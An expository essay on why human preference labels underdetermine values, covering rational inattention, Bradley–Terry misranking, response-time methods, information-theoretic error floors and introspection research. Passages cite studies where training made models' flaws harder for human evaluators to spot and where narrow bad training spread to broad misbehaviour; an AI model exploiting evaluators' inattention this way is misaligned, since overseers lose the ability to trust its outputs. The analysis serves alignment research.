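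Asking several people doesn't separate the two limits either. Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate each labeller's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without an answer key, but their method estimates a labeller's total error, not its causes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides the error into the difficulty of the item, the labeller's lasting tendencies and passing circumstances such as tiredness. These categories are useful for managing a labelling project, but a single category can include both errors of thinking and errors of expression. A lasting tendency could be a lack of medical knowledge, which affects thinking, or a habit of favouring one label, which may affect only the answer. Similarly, a tired person can misread a paragraph or press the wrong button.

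### Attention times value

The calculation so far treats every comparison as equally hard. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, drops that assumption and finds that even less can be determined from the labels. Xing starts from rational inattention, an economic theory in which taking in information requires effort and people take in only as much as seems worthwhile. Someone choosing between answers that seem about equally good may sensibly decide not to check every claim.

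In the theory, a person chooses how to respond to the facts of a case so as to maximise their expected payoff minus the cost of the information they use. Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the payoffs from choosing each answer given the actual facts, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ the chances of choosing them given those facts. Let $\bar p_A$ and $\bar p_B$ be the chances averaged over all the facts that might have been true, and $\kappa$ the cost of a unit of information. At the best trade-off, making either answer slightly more likely must bring the same net benefit:

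$$u_A-\kappa\ln\frac{p_A}{\bar p_A}=u_B-\kappa\ln\frac{p_B}{\bar p_B}$$

The logarithms measure how far the person departs from their usual tendency, which takes information and therefore costs something. Rearranging gives

$$\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}=\ln\frac{\bar p_A}{\bar p_B}+\frac{1}{\kappa}(u_A-u_B)$$

The left side is the log odds of choosing A, which is 0 for an even split and positive if A is the more likely choice. Xing writes the right side more briefly as

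$$\text{log odds}=\eta+\beta\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in value the person would find between the answers after considering everything relevant. The attention factor $\beta$ is high when information is easy to acquire and low when it is hard to acquire. The default $\eta$ is a lean towards one answer regardless of its merits. Xing derives the equation only for a person facing a particular set of facts. Applying it to preference data in general is a modelling assumption, and $\eta$ then also includes the effects of the answers' order and format.

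For the woman asking about care homes, answer B is worth 1 more than answer A under the weights used earlier. With an attention factor of 1 and no default, she would choose B 73% of the time. If the warning about the tenancy is hard to spot and attention falls to 0.2, she chooses B only 55% of the time. Adding a default of 0.5 towards A, perhaps because A opens more pleasantly, lowers that to 43%, even though her values haven't changed.

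The Bradley–Terry model treats the log odds of choosing one option over another as the difference between their scores. This works if every comparison gets the same attention and there are no defaults, since all the scores are then scaled by the same factor. If attention varies, the model will estimate a large difference as small when people hardly noticed it.

### What an even split can mean

A nearly even split therefore has two explanations in Xing's model. The answers may be almost equally good, like two versions of a thank-you note. Or one may be much better in a way that takes effort to see, as when one of two programs has a security hole. Xing considers the second possibility especially dangerous where safety is at stake, because evaluators miss subtle faults.

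The same problem arises when the split isn't even. If about 60% of people choose A, the log odds are about 0.4, and all of these explanations fit:

| Value of A minus value of B | Attention | Default towards A | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

In the last row, most people choose the worse answer. Xing proves that for any values of the answers and any attention factors, some set of defaults will reproduce the observed choices exactly. If defaults are ruled out, each majority must favour the better answer, but the labels still don't determine how much better it is. More labels would measure the 0.4 more precisely without showing how it divides up. When attention is low, more labels are also needed to learn the same amount, since the information in a label falls roughly with the square of the attention factor.

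Xing's equation leaves out some possible causes of an even split. Half the labellers may firmly prefer A and the other half B, so pooling their answers hides two strong preferences. Or the labellers may have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the usual training procedure assumes that each person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining answers recovers the truth when people disagree. If people have no preference, Xing's equation has no value difference for attention to multiply.

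### Where expression hides in the equation

One might hope that the attention factor at least measures the cognitive limit. It would if people reported their verdicts perfectly, but the same factor also absorbs noise in expression. Suppose a person's verdict follows Xing's equation without a default, and their click then misreports the verdict at rate $b$. The chance of a click on A is

$$b+(1-2b)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

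When $\beta\Delta$ is small, the log odds of the click are approximately $(1-2b)\beta\Delta$. With an attention factor of $\beta = 0.2$ and a misreporting probability of $b = 0.05$, the clicks look like those of somebody who reports perfectly but has an attention factor of 0.18. Xing says that the factor absorbs attention, effort and acuity, but it also absorbs slips in reporting.

Very obvious comparisons can partly separate the two limits. If one answer is excellent and the other is gibberish, nearly everyone should judge correctly, so any remaining errors should come from clicking the wrong button. If people did that 5% of the time, the choices would stay at 95 to 5 however obvious the comparison became. But people who click without reading would produce a similar ceiling, and their errors occur because they never formed a judgement. We also can't learn much from slips on easy comparisons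 about whether two buttons can express a divided judgement on a hard one.

Default choices are just as hard to attribute to a limit of thinking or of expression. A labeller may favour the left-hand answer because reading it first shaped their opinion (thinking) or because their hand rests near the left button (expression).

### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

Uneven attention can do more damage than blurring the sizes of differences. Xing constructs three answers, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. A might be careful but so dense that its merits are hard to see, while B is plainly decent and C plainly bad. There are no defaults, and every majority favours the better answer. The example works for a range of small log odds, and the figures here use 0.1 as the basic unit.

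| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Share choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| B against C | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 62.2% |

Now fit Bradley–Terry scores, with each pair equally common and C's score set to 0. The fit has to balance its errors on the two comparisons that involve A, and likewise for B. For small log odds, this gives two equations:

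$$2r_A-r_B=0.1+0.1=0.2,\qquad 2r_B-r_A=0.5-0.1=0.4$$

The solution is $r_A\approx0.27$ and $r_B\approx0.33$, so the reward model ranks B above A, although A is better and most people chose it over B.

When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks answers by their total wins. Over 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins about 105 times and B about 110, so it ranks B above A. B's lead comes entirely from its frequent wins against C, the comparison that was easiest to judge.

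A reward model trained on these clicks would score the plain answer above the better one, and more clicks of the same kind would only increase its confidence. Here, a developer who saw the direct comparison between A and B could catch the mistake. But in real preference data, most pairs of answers are never compared directly, so the reward model has to infer their order from other comparisons.

### Cycles in real votes

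The example also suggests a test of whether each answer has a single score. If it does, A's lead over B in log odds plus B's lead over C should equal A's lead over C. Here the first two leads add up to 0.6 (0.1 + 0.5), but A's lead over C is 0.1. Xing proves that a set of scores can reproduce the log odds exactly only if the log odds add up in this way around every loop of comparisons.

Xing looked for such imbalances in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from two language models. The dataset has 57,477 comparisons of 64 models. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. About 4.2% of the squared variation in the log odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could account for it. Chance produces some imbalance too, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from the best-fitting scores. The cyclic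 share averaged 2.5% in the simulations, and only about 1 in 120 simulations reached the observed figure.

This is fairly good evidence that a single score per model can't fully describe the votes, but weak evidence about attention. Xing acknowledges that combining votes from many people on many questions can produce cycles by itself. If one voter ranks three models X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X and a third Z, X, Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one, even if all three voters pay perfect attention. The result also weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, to a level that chance would match or exceed about 6% of the time.

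The misfit was also small. The best set of scores lost about 0.0034 bits per comparison, and part of that was noise. Large reversals like the one in the three-answer example may therefore be uncommon among these models, but comparing whole models averages over the individual answers where hidden faults would matter.

A biased dataset can also pass the test. If everyone is biased towards familiar formats by the same amount, the log odds still sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model then fits perfectly, and its scores include the bias as if it were part of what people value.

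### Adding a stopwatch

If clicks alone can't separate the effects of attention from those of value, a developer could record other data too. Response time is the obvious choice because it takes almost no effort to collect. People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they are torn.

Xing tested how much response time adds, using an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew the true difference in closeness, which ranged in steps from 0 to 3 in either direction. One choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when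 the difference was largest.

The ratio of 350 exaggerates the contrast. Each size of difference appeared equally often on both sides, so knowing that someone chose the left bar could reveal little about the size. The 0.035 bits is also small compared with the maximum of 2 bits for four possible sizes, so a developer would need many timings to learn much.

The experiment does show that people vary in sensitivity. The same step in angle shifted the log odds six times as much for the most sensitive participant as for the least. An extra second spent looking at a bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, about as much as one full step in the true difference. But Xing notes that people may look longer at a bar because they are already about to choose it.

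Methods for using response time in preference learning mostly rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence builds up over time, pushed towards the better option by the value difference and jostled by random noise. The person decides when the total reaches a barrier on either side. A cautious person has a distant barrier, so they take longer and make fewer mistakes. If $a$ is the distance to the barrier and choices count as +1 and −1, the model implies

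$$\frac{\text{value difference}}{a}=\frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average decision time}}$$

If a shopper rejects two products ten times each, taking two seconds each time for the first and one second for the second, the choices alone don't show which product the shopper dislikes more. The formula gives −0.5 for the first and −1 for the second, which implies that the shopper dislikes the second twice as much.

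*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this formula in a program that asks a series of questions to find the option a person likes best. In simulations built from three datasets of real choices and response times, the program made fewer mistakes within the same total time than one that used choices alone. The benefit came mainly from strong preferences, where people nearly always choose the same way. Response times added little for weak preferences, which limits their use for interpreting even splits, where the choices are most ambiguous.

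Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the idea to reward models trained on a fixed set of comparisons. Their method makes rough estimates of the scores and expected response times, then fits the final scores in a way that limits the effect of small errors in those estimates. For simple linear reward models, they prove that the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows far more slowly. They also tested it on about 500,000 examples from a dataset of generated images and again got more accurate scores. But they simulated both the choices and the response times with the drift-diffusion model, so the experiment shows only that the method works if people behave as that model assumes.

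*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that each labeller answers faster when a preference is stronger, and trains the reward model to give each labeller's faster comparisons larger differences in score. With simulated response times, it matched the standard method using 61% to 83% as much data. With real response times from MultiPref, a dataset of language-model replies judged by 227 crowd workers, response time was not a useful signal.

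Agreement among the four people who judged each comparison worked better, adding 3.0 percentage points on a separate benchmark for reward models. But agreement comes from the labels themselves, so it can't separate what people value from what they pay attention to, or limits of thinking from limits of expression.

### Does response time measure thinking?

Kaufmann and colleagues offer a likely explanation for the failure on MultiPref. Workers there also rated the strength of their preference, judged several separate qualities and wrote a justification, all of which may have lengthened the recorded time. If so, the time until a worker submitted the form included both thinking and expression, and a slow response could mean that the worker was torn or had a lot to write.

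Drift-diffusion methods try to handle this by subtracting a "non-decision time" that covers everything except weighing the options. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* treats it as a known constant for each person, and found that ignoring it made little difference in simulations. A constant is reasonable when someone glances at two snacks or two bars, but Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks non-decision time may depend on the text. Someone comparing two 300-word answers spends most of the time reading and weighs the answers while reading them, so there may be no separate non-decision time to subtract.

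With only two buttons, clicking takes a fraction of a second, so nearly all the time is spent reading and deciding. Even then, hesitation isn't always a sign of unfinished thinking. In the second version of the care-home example, the woman hesitated only because neither button matched her judgement, but the formula would treat her delay as a sign of a weak preference. In the first version, she missed the warning and had no reason to hesitate. If she clicked quickly, the formula would treat her mistaken choice of A as a strong preference and give it more influence on the scores.

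Response time also says less about hidden differences than Xing suggests. Xing argues that it supplies what a developer needs to separate a near tie from a large difference that the person failed to see. But in the drift-diffusion model, only the evidence a person actually takes in can push them towards an answer. Three labellers illustrate the problem, with times in the model's own units:

| | Difference the person perceives | Distance to barrier | Chance of choosing the better answer | Average decision time |
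|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie, careful labeller | 0.05 | 1 | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Large difference, mostly hidden from a careful labeller | 0.05 | 1 | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Clear difference, hasty labeller | 0.25 | 0.2 | 52.5% | 0.04 |

All three labellers produce the same labels. Response times identify the hasty labeller, who takes a twenty-fifth as long as the others. They can't separate the other two, because a difference that someone doesn't perceive affects neither their choice nor their speed. The bar experiment couldn't test this because its harder comparisons always had smaller differences, so it never included a large difference that was hard to see.

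In a programming task run by Wen and colleagues, evaluators made many more mistakes after training had made the programs' faults harder to find, but they took only slightly longer over each program. Someone looking only at the time taken would hardly have noticed the increase in mistakes.

Eye movements are more informative about where a loss occurred, but only when they show that something went unread. If the woman never looked at the sentence about the tenancy, the warning can't have affected her judgement, and no answer form could have recovered it. If she did read the sentence, she may have understood it and been unable to say so, or she may have read it without thinking of her father. To tell these apart, a researcher would need evidence of what she concluded before she answered.

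## Whether collecting more answers removes the limit

Cao argues that developers can't get accurate results from unreliable clicks just by collecting more of them, although pollsters get fairly accurate results from unreliable individual answers. Cao proves a minimum error that doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, and concludes that "adding labels alone cannot cross the bound". If Cao is right, developers still need to know where a click went wrong, however many clicks they collect.

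### A floor under the error

The proof describes a guessing game. A person has one of $M$ possible value targets, all equally likely, and a learning system has to act after receiving one answer. Acting on the right target costs at most $\varepsilon$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and acting on a wrong one costs at least $\varepsilon+\Delta$. Let $\bar C$ be the smaller of the cognitive and articulation capacities in each context, averaged over contexts and measured in bits. Then

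$$\text{average cost}\;\ge\;(\varepsilon+\Delta)\left(1-\frac{\bar C+1}{\log_2 M}\right)$$

and the floor is zero if the bracket is negative.

Identifying one of 1,024 possible targets takes 10 bits, since $2^{10}=1{,}024$. If the answer is a click on one of two buttons, it carries at most 1 bit, and the error rate in guessing the target is at least $1-2/10$, or 80%.

The argument behind this is Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. The system starts with 10 bits of uncertainty and the click removes at most one, so at least 9 remain. Now imagine that the system guesses, and someone who knows the target corrects the guess. They first tell the system whether it was right, which takes at most 1 bit. If it was wrong, they also tell it which of the other 1,023 targets was correct, which takes just under 10 bits. When the system is wrong with probability $P_e$, a correction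 therefore takes at most $1+10P_e$ bits on average. The click and the correction together identify the target completely, so the correction must supply the missing 9 bits:

$$9\;\le\;1+10P_e,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P_e\ge 0.8$$

Cao's version replaces the one bit in the click with the capacity $\bar C$. Solving the formula for $\bar C$ gives the capacity a developer would need for a given error. In this example, an answer would have to carry at least 8 bits to get the error down to 10%.

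The floor is the guaranteed minimum error, and the real error can be much higher. One click can only divide the 1,024 targets into two groups, and the system then has to pick one target from the remaining group, so it will be right at most 2 times in 1,024.

The example also treats every wrong guess as equally bad, which may make the floor look worse than it is in practice. Suppose instead that the system must guess a person's ranking of ten answers, and its error is the share of pairs it puts in the wrong order. There are about 3.6 million possible rankings (21.8 bits), but two of them may differ in only one of the 45 pairs. With one bit of feedback, the formula then guarantees only that the error is at least about 2% of pairs. Applying the formula to a smaller set of rankings that differ more from one another could give a higher floor.

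### One answer for each target

The number of labels doesn't appear in Cao's formula because the system in the theorem receives only one answer about each target. Cao treats a dataset as a series of separate cases, each with a newly drawn target. A million clicks can carry a million times as much information as one, but the system then has a million targets to identify. With more data, the system can learn what a click usually means, but even a system that interprets clicks perfectly gets at most one bit about each target.

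In that setting, Cao is right that more labels can't help. But the setting changes if all the clicks concern one person's stable values. A developer could ask the woman with the ageing father about trial stays, then about costs, then about how much say her brother should have. If each question splits the remaining possibilities in half and she answers perfectly, $n$ answers carry $n$ bits and the floor becomes

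$$1-\frac{n+1}{10}$$

The floor falls to 60% after three answers, 40% after five and zero after nine. The system can still make errors when the floor is zero, because nine perfect answers leave two possible targets and a guess between them will be wrong half the time. The tenth answer identifies the target.

This contradicts the practical advice a developer might take from the theorem, but not the theorem itself, since one could count her nine clicks as a single long answer with a capacity of nine bits.

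Nine answers is also optimistic. If she answers each question wrongly 20% of the time, an answer carries at most 0.28 bits, and the floor can't reach zero before the 33rd answer. Later questions may also be harder. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013) models a person and a machine searching together for a hidden target, and assumes that the person makes more errors as the questions get finer. In that model, the person helps most in the first few rounds. The woman may find it easy to say whether she wants her father to be able to return home, but hard to say how many months of rent on an empty flat that would be worth.

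Xing also uses Fano's argument, but applies it to one fixed set of values that the system is trying to identify from many labels:

$$P_e\;\ge\;1-\frac{\sum_t d_t+1}{\log_2 M}$$

Here $d_t$ is the maximum information, in bits, that label $t$ can provide for distinguishing any two of the $M$ candidates, given all the earlier labels. This information adds up over labels, even when the developer chooses each question based on earlier answers. So for a fixed target, more labels can lower the floor. How quickly they lower it depends on the attention factor $\beta$, which describes how strongly a real difference in value affects people's choices, because $d_t$ shrinks roughly with $\beta^2$.

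Xing works out what this means for the simplest task, deciding which of two answers is better. If the difference in value is $\delta$ and the developer will accept a risk $\alpha$ of getting it wrong, the number of independent labels must be at least

$$\frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

For a difference of 1 and a risk of 5%, an attention factor of 1 requires at least 4 labels. A factor of 0.2, as in the earlier example of the hidden warning, requires at least 81, and a majority vote would need about 270. In terms of the minimum, raising attention from 0.2 to 1 is therefore equivalent to collecting 25 times as many labels. At zero attention, no number of labels is enough. Xing concludes that a few comparisons people attend to closely can be worth more than many that they don't.

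The calculation assumes that nobody leans towards either answer for reasons unrelated to its merits. In the earlier example, such a lean meant that only 43% of people chose the better answer, so collecting more clicks would make the developer more confident that the worse answer was better.

Cao's and Xing's bounds therefore apply to different situations, and real preference data contains some of both. Some of what the woman wants, such as not being lectured, may be stable across all her requests. Other wants, such as what she wants for her father this winter, may apply only to this one. If 6 of her 10 bits are stable and the system has learned them from earlier clicks, 4 bits remain for the new request. After one click about it, the floor is $1-2/4$, or 50%. That is better than 80%, but further clicks about her old requests won't lower it.

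A chatbot usually has even less information than the system in Cao's theorem, which receives the person's feedback before it acts. The chatbot has to answer before the woman clicks, if she clicks at all, so any information about what is new in her request has to come from the request itself.

### Errors that average out and errors that stay

Even for a fixed target, information adds up only if later answers bring something new. Whether they do depends on whether a person's errors are fresh, meaning the person might not repeat them when answering again, or persistent, meaning the person will make them every time. Neither Cao nor Xing develops this distinction, so the argument here is an inference from their bounds, not a result that either proves.

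Asking the same question repeatedly averages out errors that are independent across attempts. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority of three attempts is wrong 10.4% of the time, the majority of five 5.8%, and the majority of nine 2.0%. If the person instead always gets the same 20% of questions wrong, the error rate stays at 20% however many attempts are collected.

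Persistent errors can also limit what any number of different questions will reveal. Suppose the woman's settled understanding of what she wants for her father contains only 3 of the 10 bits, and every answer she gives comes from that understanding. By the data processing inequality, her answers together can't carry more than 3 bits about the target, so the floor stays at $1-4/10$, or 60%. The table compares her with someone who understands their values completely. The lowest achievable error assumes perfect answers to well-chosen questions, and that her 3 bits sort the targets into eight equal groups.

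| Answers | Floor, all 10 bits understood | Lowest achievable error | Floor, 3 bits understood | Lowest achievable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 99.8% | 80% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 60% | 99.2% | 60% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 40% | 96.9% | 60% | 99.2% |
| 9 | 0% | 50% | 60% | 99.2% |
| 10 or more | 0% | 0% | 60% | 99.2% |

Xing's bound accounts for redundant labels, because a label that only repeats what earlier ones conveyed has a $d_t$ of zero. But the estimate of how many labels a developer needs treats every label as an independent draw.

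Computer scientists have studied a close parallel, which is sorting a list by comparing two items at a time when some comparisons come out wrong. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) covers errors that occur independently each time a comparison is made. An algorithm can then repeat each comparison, take the majority result and very probably recover the correct order. The number of repetitions needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) covers comparisons that return the same result however often they are repeated. No algorithm can then reliably recover the exact order, but if fewer than a quarter of comparisons are wrong, the paper's algorithm very probably puts every item near its proper place.

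An approximate order survives because the errors on different pairs are independent. An item that wrongly loses to one neighbour will usually get correct results against others. Developers can likewise ask other questions when an error is tied to one question. If the woman always misreads one pair of answers, her choices between other pairs about the tenancy can correct the mistake. Different questions stop helping when one misunderstanding affects all her answers. For example, she might not know that her father can't get his flat back once he gives it up.

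Either stage, thinking or expression, can produce either kind of error:

| | Fresh | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | She is tired and misses the warning today, but would notice it tomorrow | She doesn't know that giving up the flat is final |
| Expression | She means to click "B" and hits "A" | She always takes "more helpful" to mean "more polite" |

Even after many repetitions, a developer can't tell from the remaining error which stage it comes from. In the earlier cases, thinking failed 20% of the time and expression 5%, or the reverse. Suppose only one kind of error persists under endless repetition. If the developer is still wrong 20% of the time, the cause could be thinking errors in the first case or expression errors in the second. A 5% error rate could likewise come from either stage.

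Repeated answers can overcome the narrowness of a two-button form, so narrowness alone doesn't make the form a persistent limit. The woman who wanted B's advice in A's manner couldn't say so with one click. If a later screen offered her that answer against A, she would choose it, and the two clicks together would convey what she wanted. The one-bit limit applies to each click, not to everything a person can tell a developer. This weakens the simplest argument that expression is the limit, at least for values that stay the same long enough to be asked about many times. Collecting more answers still doesn't solve the problem of people who misread the question every time, or whose forms never offer the comparison that matters.

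### How often people repeat their mistakes

The balance between independent and persistent errors varies with the task. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated only 68% of their preferences after three days. They were less consistent when they had first called an answer "slightly better" than when they had called it "much better", and the researchers kept only the "much better" comparisons for later tests. If independent errors caused all the inconsistency, asking several times would have made many of the dropped comparisons usable.

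*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found the opposite pattern when people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. After a long delay, the annotators saw some pairs again in reverse order, and no rating moved by more than one point. Averaging would have changed these ratings very little, whether or not they were right. But people may find similarity easier to judge consistently than preference.

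Psychologists have used factual questions to test whether asking the same person twice improves accuracy. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes an experiment in which Vul and Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than one guess, and the gain was larger for people who made the second guess three weeks later. The delay made the two guesses more independent, so more of the error cancelled out.

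Practice can remove the benefit of averaging one person's repeated answers. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, briefly showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks and asked how many they had seen. Averaging one person's estimates helped, and averaging across people helped more. In a second experiment, 12 practice trials with feedback first made people much more accurate. Each person's estimates then varied so little that averaging them no longer helped, although averaging across people still did. A developer who pays experts for labels may therefore gain little by asking each expert twice.

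Asking other people helps with estimating the number of asterisks because everyone is estimating the same number. The woman's brother may notice something about the tenancy that she missed, but he may also want something different for their father. Averaging their answers would cancel some of her mistakes but also mix her values with his.

Other people can also share her mistakes. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after the model had trained on judgements of its arguments. If each evaluator had erred independently with that probability on every question, a majority vote of nine would have been wrong even more often, about 70% of the time.

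### How many bits feedback has to supply

The floor depends heavily on the 10 bits assumed in these examples. Cao expects the capacity a developer needs to grow in proportion to $\log_2 M$, so serving people with more varied values would take proportionally better feedback. Feedback doesn't have to supply all the information about a person's values, though, which makes this obstacle less serious.

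Some information about what a person wants comes from the request itself. Cao's proof assumes that the target is independent of the context, so the woman's question would give the system no information about what she wanted. But someone who asks how to move a father into care has already ruled out most of what a person could want from a chatbot. If her question narrows the 1,024 targets to four equally likely ones, only 2 bits remain, and the proof's floor on the error after a single click drops to zero. The lowest error actually achievable is then 50%, instead of 99.8%.

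Language models also learn about human values in pretraining, the first stage of training, from a very large amount of text that includes many descriptions of what people care about. Feedback may therefore only have to point the model towards what it has already learned. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how little information this kind of adaptation can take for ordinary tasks. They searched for the shortest program that would adapt a pretrained model to reach a given score. On school maths problems, none of their unadapted models got more than 29.6% right. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought one of them to 72.2%.

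Reaching the best possible score took far more bits. A smaller model needed about 5 million for the maths problems and 25 million for a test of following instructions. After the model's later stages of training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. That training included data for both tests, which may explain part of the drop.

The results from Vergara-Browne and colleagues make it plausible that a pretrained model needs much less information from people than a system that starts with nothing. But these figures don't mean that 4,358 clicks could teach a model someone's values, because the tasks were maths, translation and following instructions, where the scoring rule is fixed. The researchers also counted only the finished program and not the training data they used to find it, and even a short program can take a long time to find.

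Some people who work on alignment argue that human values have few dimensions, meaning that a person's many particular preferences come from a small number of underlying concerns. If they are right, a system that learned how much weight the person gives each concern could predict those preferences, and it could need far fewer answers to do so. If a developer needs 5 bits to describe each weight, ten weights take 50 bits and a thousand take 5,000. At 0.28 bits per click, that is at least 180 clicks for ten weights and about 18,000 for a thousand.

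Supporters cite experiments in which training a language model to behave badly in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, made it behave badly in many others. Researchers could control much of this change by adjusting one or a few directions in the model's internal activity, so the model seems to represent good and bad behaviour partly along a simple scale.

A simple scale inside a model doesn't make the values simple. A postcode identifies a street in a few characters, but only for someone who already has the map. Similarly, a single number can make a model behave better because the model's other parameters already contain a detailed picture of good behaviour. The argument therefore supports the claim that feedback to a pretrained model can be brief more strongly than the claim that anyone could describe human values briefly from scratch. It also gives little evidence about whether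 the model's picture matches what a particular person wants.

One could test the claim by collecting more choices from the same people and checking when predictions of their next choices stop improving. If values have about ten dimensions, the improvement should stop after a few hundred comparisons. But it would also stop then if people's values had many more dimensions and they had worked out only ten of them. Their choices would be just as easy to predict, and the remaining dimensions would never appear in the data.

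## Whether people can report the values they act on

A developer who suspects that people can't express what they value could check by asking them. Suppose someone chooses the home they would rent from each of a hundred pairs. A statistician can estimate from these choices how much weight the person gave to factors such as size and traffic. The person can then say how much weight they think they gave each factor. If the two sets of weights match, the person can report what they acted on, and if not, the cause may be an articulation limit.

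Comparing people's reports with their choices doesn't show whether they chose well. A tenant who picks every home by its kitchen, and says so, has reported accurately, even if they come to hate the commute. For the same reason, the comparison can't detect a cognitive limit. If the woman with the ageing father overlooks the tenancy in every answer she reads, it will affect neither her choices nor her report, so the two will match even though both omit what matters most to her.

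### Stockings and job applicants

The best-known answer from psychology is that people are bad at reporting the values they act on. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

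People also reported influences that had no effect. In another experiment, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, but 86% of those who read the description said it added to the impact.

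Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons name a cause that seems plausible for that kind of decision, rather than remembering how they decided. If so, an outsider should be able to identify the causes equally well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by giving women the file of a job applicant. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee at the interview. The women judged the applicant and said how each detail had affected their judgments, while observers who never saw the file guessed what the effects would be.

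For judgements of intelligence, both groups were nearly right. Their answers had correlations of 0.94 and 0.98 with the real effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Participants' reports were much less accurate for how much they liked the applicant (−0.31), how sympathetic they thought she would be (0.14) and how flexible they thought she would be (0.11). The observers did about as badly. If the reasons people give are generally like this, a comment box would mostly collect common opinions about what makes an answer good, which a developer could get from anyone.

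Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, think the researchers in the stockings experiment asked shoppers about the wrong thing. Shoppers tended to examine the pairs from left to right. If they compared each pair with the one before and kept the later one unless it seemed worse, they would end up with the last pair. Position would then affect only the order in which they looked, and they would be right to say they had judged quality. Newell and Shanks also cite later studies in which people explained their own responses better than observers could.

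The job-applicant experiment has a different weakness. Its correlations compare group averages, and each rests on only five details. Each participant read only one version of the file, so the researchers couldn't measure how the spilled coffee had affected any particular woman. It may have made some women like the applicant more and others less, and each woman may have known how it affected her.

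Nisbett and Wilson's claim is narrower than people often assume. They deny only that people can observe the process that produces a judgement, and accept that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. On that view, a labeller could know that she dislikes being lectured without knowing that this dislike determined her last choice. A developer would still learn a lot if she reported the dislike.

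### Experts and their own rules

Other psychologists studied one judge at a time, which avoids the problem with averages. They asked a stockbroker, for example, to rate many companies described by the same few indicators, and used regression to find the weights that best predicted the ratings. They then asked how important each indicator had been, often by having the broker divide 100 points among them. In a 1972 study described by Newell and Shanks, the correlation between 13 stockbrokers' stated and fitted weights was only 0.34. Judges tended to overstate the importance of minor indicators and understate that of major ones.

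Nisbett and Wilson were struck that almost all these studies found at least some match between the weights people reported and the weights they used. They attributed this to training, since a stockbroker can recite the rules that stockbrokers learn without having to introspect. They recommended checking whether brokers' reports predicted their own weights better than their beliefs about the average broker did.

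But a poor match isn't necessarily the judge's fault. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these studies compare two attempts to recover a judge's rule, one by statistics and one by asking the judge. Noise in either will pull the correlation down. By a standard formula in psychological testing,

$$r_{\text{measured}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{q_{\text{fitted}}\,q_{\text{stated}}}$$

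where each $q$ is the share of the variation in a measurement that isn't noise. If that share were 0.8 for the fitted weights and 0.5 for the stated ones, a measured correlation of 0.34 would mean a true one of about 0.54. Those shares are invented, but Newell and Shanks note that judges usually state their weights once, at the end of what may be hundreds of decisions, while the fitted weights draw on every decision.

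The choice of cases can also make people appear to lack self-knowledge. Newell and Shanks give the example of a doctor who treats excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable signs, because real patients often have both. Researchers like to invent patients in whom the two are unrelated, so that they can measure the influence of each separately. If the doctor relies on excess weight for some of these patients and blood pressure for others, the regression will show that each has a moderate influence, although the doctor will call both very important.

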